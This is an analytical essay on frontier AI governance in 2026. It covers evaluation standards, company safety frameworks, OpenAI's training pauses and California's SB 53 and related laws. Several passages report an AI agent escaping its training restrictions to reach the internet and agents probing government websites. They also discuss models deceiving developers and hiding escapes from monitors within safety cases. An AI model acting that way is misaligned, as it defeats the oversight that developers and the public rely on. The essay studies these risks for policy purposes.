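A standards committee looking for a well-designed test in the spring of 2026 might well have chosen ARC-AGI-3, which is meant to measure reasoning in unfamiliar situations. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent.

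| Date | Model and setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Astra results, which ARC Prize verified, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and gives the Claude score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The whole change took eight months. NIST observed in its 2024 plan that international consensus standards are typically slow to develop. The European committee took more than five years to publish its first one. A committee that began work on ARC-AGI-3 in March would probably still have been discussing a draft when a model got everything right.

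If the standard had required an outside review of any model scoring above 50 per cent, it would have raised the same choice as a compute threshold. The cutoff could have continued to cover every model with a certain ability, but it would soon have stopped singling out the few most capable ones. Evaluators call a test "saturated" when the leading models all score too well for it to distinguish between them.

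The choice of test setup can also determine whether a model needs a review, as Astra's two scores show. If the threshold for review had been 75 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 would have needed one on the standard setup and Astra would not, but on the adapted setup Astra would have needed one too. The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between companies, but the adapted one is a better guide to what a model can do. A regulator worried about misuse should prefer the adapted setup, because a capable attacker will also adapt their tools to the model.

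ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger either, so it would have been of little use as a safety standard even in March. A standard on how to test, requiring evaluators to justify their choice of test, describe the setup and replace saturated tests, would have been as useful in November as in March. It would also have required the developer to explain the gap between 70.3 and 100. NIST's warning about getting ahead of the science therefore applies strongly to named tests and pass marks, but much less to rules on how to conduct and report tests.

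### What the institutes had agreed by late 2026

Most official work on these questions takes place in the international network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its present name refers to measurement instead of safety. The American member is NIST's AI centre, CAISI. By October 2026, official documents were using the name CAISSI (Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), apparently for the same body.

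Members met in San Diego in December 2025. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which they agreed. Evaluators should:

- say what an evaluation is for
- make their methods open and repeatable
- match the test conditions to the purpose
- check the quality of the results
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
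- state uncertainty and consider whether the results hold outside the test
- take account of different languages and cultures

NIST (2026) called this a "preliminary consensus". The advice is sensible, but most of it would apply equally well to a drug trial or a school examination. Sixteen months earlier, UK AISI had called risk models essential for assessing risk, but the members had still not agreed on whether evaluations should use them at all. They also left open what evaluators with little money should test first, how much to publish when a method might help attackers, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

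The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is more specific, with advice on dividing up questions, keeping records and checking AI graders against people. But it covers only automated tests that someone else has designed. It leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results, as well as red-teaming, AI agents, uplift studies and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. These exclusions include most of the methods an official would need to find out whether a model would help a terrorist.

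NIST's own work was at a similar stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 and admitted that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Comments closed in March, and the network was still citing the draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded that accuracy on a benchmark shows too little about whether an AI agent is reliable. NIST's *New Report* offered statistical methods for analysing benchmark results. NIST turned to uplift only on 24 November, when *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment until 22 February 2027.

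All these documents are voluntary, and none is a formal technical standard. The proposed order of work has not changed since 2024. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) announced that the institute would work with companies on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It also acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several practices that developers use to manage risk.

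### Whether waiting produced the science, and who set practice meanwhile

Research advanced between 2024 and 2026, and evaluators now have free software, an agreed vocabulary and written advice about mistakes that were common two years ago. But the hardest questions in Apollo's 2024 essay still have no settled answers, so a regulator who waited for those answers before making any rules would still have no rules. These questions include how close a test comes to measuring a model's full ability and how much of the model's possible behaviour it covers.

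The advances came from governments that paid for institutes and from people who tested real models to real deadlines, not from waiting. UK AISI learned by running tests how poorly results carry over between areas of hacking, and NIST based its January draft partly on its experience of evaluating frontier models with American developers. This supports the Technical-first side's call for research, but it also suggests that a duty to test, even with imperfect methods, could speed up the science by creating more cases to learn from. It is impossible to say whether it would have done so in the United States, because for most of this period no American law required such tests.

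In the meantime, companies decide much of how AI models are tested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies on dangerous capabilities, with test thresholds they had chosen themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) criticized safety claims for still resting entirely on evaluations that companies produced or on outside assessors they selected. This overlooks the government institutes, which have tested several models before release, although those tests depended on the companies' cooperation.

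The US government also relied on private expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, wrote a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September. The case for settling technical questions first assumes that outside researchers can find a framework's mistakes, which they cannot do if the framework is secret. There may still be good security reasons for keeping the test questions secret.

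The European Union published its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models before the institutes had agreed on how to test them. The code asks developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, but it does not require a particular test. Developers can therefore change tests as the science improves, but the Commission has to judge whether each choice is good enough while the science is still unsettled.

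## Company safety frameworks

Several developers published safety frameworks while official institutes were still working out how to test frontier models. A framework names the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. A company can adopt one before anyone has finished the tests or the safeguards, so frameworks may avoid the dispute over whether to start with technical questions or with goals and values.

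### If-then commitments

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays its work until they are. According to the essay, even the most powerful models of the time could not yet cause a catastrophe, and these commitments were a way to prepare for models that could, without slowing development unnecessarily.

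A developer might promise, for example, not to release a model that can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon until filters block nearly all such help. It can make this promise before it has the filters or a reliable test. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can also accept the same promise, since someone who thinks it is twenty years away expects the promise not to delay any releases until then.

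The promise sets a goal immediately but leaves the method of measurement and the required level to be decided later. If these are still undecided when a model approaches the danger, the company has to stop work, act on a guess or change the promise, all of which Anthropic and OpenAI have done between them.

### The levels Anthropic defined and those it left open

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The policy dealt with catastrophes caused directly by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the US government's grades of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

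| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for instance | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to use | Test for signs of ASL-3, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and guard against opportunistic thieves |
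| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone | Make theft by non-state attackers unlikely, and release the model only if expert red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe |
| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and so on upwards |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It deliberately left the upper levels blank because nobody had built an ASL-4 model, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist. Anthropic compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". It also promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards.

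Only one of the two triggers for ASL-3 had a numerical threshold. A model met the autonomy trigger if it succeeded at half of the tasks on a list. The misuse trigger depended on the word "substantially", and Anthropic admitted that the necessary evaluations were "fundamentally difficult".

Anthropic dropped the number after thirteen months. In October 2024, it decided that the abilities on its list did not justify ASL-3 safeguards and turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" for further testing. The same revision ended the use of evaluations specified in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. It also doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, so that teams could spend less time running tests and more time improving them. The Technical-first view predicts this sort of early error. The error was also easy to correct, because the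 test was in a company policy rather than a statute.

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

### Stricter safeguards for a model that might not need them

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. But its policy required the stricter safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Such a rule can work even when a test is inconclusive, because the company has decided beforehand to treat a model as dangerous when it is unsure.

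The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block those that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters from theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held them. For example, if a model's parameters take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary.

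Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began work on these protections before it had a model that might require them. The company therefore completed one of the unfinished parts of its safety framework roughly on time.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. A revision dated 14 May 2025 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal the model. Anthropic argued that help with weapons was more likely to spread through a jailbreak that many users could copy than through a stolen model. That is plausible, but because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it first had to meet it, it will find it hard to persuade outsiders that its reasons were purely technical.

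The article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* raised a more serious complaint. Anthropic announced that it had ruled out Opus 4 needing ASL-4 safeguards, although it had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. But according to the policy's own list of changes, Anthropic withdrew the promise in March 2025, less than two months before Opus 4 came out. By then it had described some capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. Anthropic could therefore test the model for those capabilities, but it had not settled most of the safeguards.

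### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its May 2025 version, was a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer makes this promise unilaterally. It lists what the company plans to do regardless of what others do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to carry out those industry-wide measures if others don't.

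Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds in its safety framework had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

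The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Finally, the company feared that it could not achieve the higher safeguards alone. It cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have set easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

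These reasons rest on the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the public may end up less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies have a 1, 3 and 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, about 7 per cent in total. If the careful company pauses, it removes 1 point of risk. The pause makes the public less safe only if the company's customers and researchers move to the other two and raise their combined risk by more than 1 point.

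Now suppose the careful company's safeguards have fallen behind its models, so that its risk is 4 per cent. If it stops, it removes those 4 points, and the other two companies would each have to become over 2 points more dangerous to cancel the benefit. The 2023 promise applied to this second case, where the argument against pausing is weaker. Anthropic could reply that it would also lose its influence on safety research and policy, which the figures leave out. Nobody has measured these effects, and the company acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

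The argument also led Anthropic to change a value judgement that better tests would not have settled. In 2023 it refused to take rivals' models into account when assessing the risk from its own, because the danger from theirs would not make its own acceptable. Its 2026 policy allows it to justify going ahead partly by comparing its risk with that from other developers, provided that it explains this publicly and its board and an oversight trust approve.

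Some conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither condition holds in a close race with at least one careless company, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

### What the promise had been worth

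*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level.

Competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses when rivals are likely to continue. Anthropic can fairly answer that admitting it will not keep a promise is better than keeping its wording while quietly lowering the requirements. But the admission doesn't help people who relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

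### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own safety frameworks. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk was unacceptable unless reduced, identify ways to reduce it, and publish the result before the Paris summit of February 2025 (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). Some companies had to do little that was new. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) reported progress by citing its Preparedness Framework, which the company had published five months before the Seoul summit.

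Some of the twelve companies that METR counted in 2025, such as Nvidia, joined after Seoul, and not all twelve had thresholds that outsiders could measure. The British government had recommended "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework did not meet this standard, because two experts could reasonably disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Anthropic's list of autonomy tasks came closer, but the company had stopped using it as a trigger. Probably well under twelve companies, therefore, kept the Seoul promise in a form outsiders could check.

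Pistillo, of Apollo Research, proposes that standards bodies agree on "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model must be able to tell that it is being tested before it can deceive its testers. Tests for such skills would be more specific and give earlier warning. European experience suggests formal standards would take years, and Pistillo wants developers to begin through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum.

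### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

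On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its development for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the July break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused over safety and that its framework committed it to pausing at Critical. It also says that OpenAI had "determined" that Astra was a Critical risk, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording. If the evidence was only preliminary, OpenAI took precautions before it was sure they were required, as Anthropic had with Opus 4.

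OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had made them more urgent. The company was also rewriting its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Pistillo had already pointed out in early 2025 that it did not cover scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, even though tests of OpenAI's own o1 had raised the issue.

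Anthropic did not pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause while its safeguards remained effective. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was safer than OpenAI or only more confident.

The second pause followed an AI agent in training bypassing OpenAI's restrictions and reaching the public internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and use of software tools for its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. In October, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off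 internet access for frontier model training*).

These pauses are weak evidence against Anthropic's argument about competition, because OpenAI stopped twice on its own and still had one of the leading models in November. But a pause of about two weeks sets a company back much less than one that lasts until researchers solve a hard problem.

### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI's description of the September incident refers to a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power station operators also write them. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. Because OpenAI had written the assumption down,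 it knew which part of its argument had failed and which other training runs depended on it.

A safety case may also be wrong about how its protections work together. Suppose a model escapes its restrictions in one training run in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 2,000. If the method that gets a model past the restrictions also hides it from the monitor, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 100. A reviewer therefore has to check how good each protection is alone and whether one weakness could defeat both.

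Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes the arguments harder to complete than in aviation or nuclear power.

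In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made the approach more concrete by dividing a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move between stages. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain models in training. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

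Anthropic had moved in the same direction in February, when it replaced lists of required controls for future models with a call for "strong arguments" that the risk is contained. A company can write such an argument without a precise threshold, and can change its evidence as methods improve. But somebody has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as strong. Its policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and none of its models counted as highly capable in February. Without a good test, this approach depends on qualified and independent judges, who are also lacking. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose face the same problem.

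### Whether research or incidents moved the rules

At Anthropic and OpenAI, testing and research mostly made the rules looser or less specific, while incidents made them stricter. Experience with evaluations led Anthropic to drop its numerical trigger, fixed tests, sequence of levels and lists of controls. OpenAI blocked internet access for training runs about a month after an agent got out, but it had left a known gap in its framework open for much longer.

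However, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards without any public disaster, and one of OpenAI's two stated grounds in August was a test result. Two companies are also too few to establish a general rule. Still, it would make sense for incidents to have more influence than test results, because a break-in is harder to dispute than an ambiguous score. Learning from incidents is worrying for risks such as biological weapons, where the first clear incident could be a catastrophe.

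The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people also relax their triggers for a pause as models come close to meeting them. It considers triggers that somebody might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should pause as if they had promised to. Anyone writing a trigger today can choose one that models have already met, which weakens the exercise, but it does show the value of publishing triggers early. Without a dated document, nobody can prove that a trigger was later relaxed.

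### The defence of a promise that can change

Anthropic argues that its policy was worth having despite the revisions. Because the policy required certain safeguards before new models could launch, the company developed better classifiers, and some other companies later introduced similar ones. The frameworks also influenced the laws in California and elsewhere that now require developers to publish them.

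Anthropic also learned something from the policy that it probably would not have learned by waiting. It discovered how ambiguous its thresholds were when its staff had to decide whether a real model had crossed one. A company with no threshold could have run the same biology tests without ever having to say what the results meant. This is good evidence against the claim that all the research must come before any commitment.

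Anthropic's assessment is weaker evidence for relying on voluntary promises, because the company is judging its own policy and might have built the classifiers anyway to protect its reputation. A promise can also do harm if legislators wait because of it and the company later withdraws it.

A company could make its promises harder to abandon and still revise them as it learns. Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the oversight trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had been required to wait three months before weakening a commitment, it could still have corrected its mistakes, but neither its March nor its May 2025 revision would have taken effect in time for the launch of Opus 4.

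## California's frontier AI law and the states that followed

Since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from the largest AI developers if they break their own safety frameworks. The law that allows this, SB 53, also requires developers to publish the frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects some employees who raise safety concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because he thought it rested on too little evidence.

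### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required a developer, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance.

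Legislators had chosen a goal and a required level, and left most of the method to developers. The level would have been hard to apply. If a model gave no useful answers to 200 dangerous requests, its true rate of giving them could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent. The developer would have had to decide whether releasing it was reasonable, knowing that a court might later disagree. Under the bill, courts would have considered, among other things, whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparable models. Developers could have tried to match those protocols, but that would have done little for the public if they were all poor.

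Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it had no empirical basis.

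The objection about size gained support four months later, when DeepSeek released R1, a very capable model trained with little computation. Newsom's demand for evidence was harder to satisfy because he did not say what analysis would be enough. He pointed to guidance that NIST's AI Safety Institute was developing on national security risks. Two years later, NIST had only just opened its draft on measuring uplift for comment, so a California law that depended on that work would still be delayed.

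### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of what the state should do. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended that California make developers disclose more, protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, collect reports of harm, and match any threshold to a stated aim. They took no position on any bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to the report in its findings. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

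| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
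| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, and the developer must follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part |
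| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees and some contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Data centres | Must check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | No duty |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

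The larger fines in SB 1047 were for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the fine for a first such violation could have reached $10 million.

The biggest difference is that SB 53 requires no particular level of safety. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities and reduces risks, and then do what it described. If its framework allows it to release a model that gave no useful answers to 200 requests, the developer can do so after publishing a summary of that result. It doesn't have to guess what a court would call reasonable, but the public has no assurance that the framework is adequate.

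A developer can also change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore weaken a commitment shortly before a launch and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the law's second month, and SB 53 did not require the company to keep that promise.

Newsom objected to the computation threshold in SB 1047, which he vetoed, but he later signed SB 53, which uses the same number. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the threshold every year by regulation. Under SB 53 only the legislature can change it, which makes the law less adaptable on this point. However, a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold faces a lighter burden under SB 53, mainly paperwork.

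### The evidence dilemma

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) clearly describes the problem that California was trying to solve. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly also warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk later.

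Other companies besides Anthropic faced this dilemma in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Their report makes no policy recommendations.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", in which the state starts with rules that produce information and can use it to decide whether stricter rules are needed. Published frameworks let outsiders compare what companies test for. Incident reports show which failures happen in practice, and whistleblower protections let employees disclose what a company's documents leave out. Outside researchers can check a company's results if it cannot sue them or close their accounts for probing its models. Mistakes in such rules are easy to correct, since officials can rewrite an incident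 form that collects the wrong information.

Someone still has to decide what developers must report, which is partly a technical question. Suppose AI agents escape their developers' control 40 times in a year, and one escape injures somebody. SB 53 requires a report of the injury. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state might hear about the injury and a few of the other 39 escapes, although it would learn more from the near misses about which controls fail. SB 1047 would probably have required reports of more near misses. It covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm and involved either a critical failure of controls or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested.

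SB 53 also omits one of the report's main recommendations, a "safe harbour" to protect outside evaluators. Developers must describe how they use third parties, but they choose which ones get access.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Rishi Bommasani and co-authors defended evidence-based AI policy in *Science* in 2025. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published the same year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is invaluable but argue that requiring a high standard of evidence favours delay. Evidence of risks that are new or hard to measure may never meet that standard. Companies also hold much of the evidence because they control the models, usage records and internal test results. Casper and his co-authors note that opponents of regulating tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s also called for more evidence.

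Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that policymakers should prioritize both rigorous evidence and scientific consensus. He finds no established process for reaching that consensus on AI and wants NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, to create one. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors use standard terms for how likely they think a finding is and record disagreements. But the panel's main reports come out about every five years, which is slow for a field where a test like ARC-AGI-3 can become outdated within months. Although Bommasani acknowledges that consensus often comes slowly, he would rather pursue it aggressively than see governments make policy without it.

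The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. In the California report, Bommasani and his co-authors count modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. Casper and his co-authors want the first AI rules to help people identify and study risks, which is close to what the California report recommends.

The remaining question is who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. SB 1047 would have placed much of that burden on developers, who have most of the data, but Newsom's veto placed it on the legislature, which has very little.

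Businesses do not seem to make up for this when governments ask for comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). Comparing comments of equal length, they found that universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

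Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses are not overwhelming regulators with technical information, at least not through public comments. They also think the findings conflict with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delaying tactic. The study cannot show motive. It counts citations without assessing their quality, it misses data that companies describe without citing anything, and many of the businesses do not develop AI. But one would expect this result if companies keep their best evidence to themselves.

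States cannot rely on expert committees to fill the gap either. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that the reports emphasised benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

In his signing statement, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that a first violation can bring a $1 million penalty.

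Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, starting on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the act takes effect in 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028.

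DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the audits and sees a de facto national standard emerging. Their similarity spares developers from conflicting demands, but if the other two states copied a mistake from California, all three legislatures may have to correct it.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

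| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

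All three would revive the strongest part of SB 1047, the power to stop a release, and give it to a regulator. The regulator would have to decide how much evidence of danger or safety is enough. Evaluators inside the companies would at least see the data needed to answer that question. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, giving officials some time to work out what to look for.

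### Whether a date can produce an audit method

SB 1047 put its audit requirements in the wrong order, since yearly audits would have begun in January 2026 but the state had until January 2027 to issue the binding rules for auditors. Amendments proposed in a California Assembly analysis would have started the audits in 2028, the year Illinois later chose. Illinois legislators had first planned to start in 2027. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that they moved the date and clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after several parties, including Anthropic, raised concerns.

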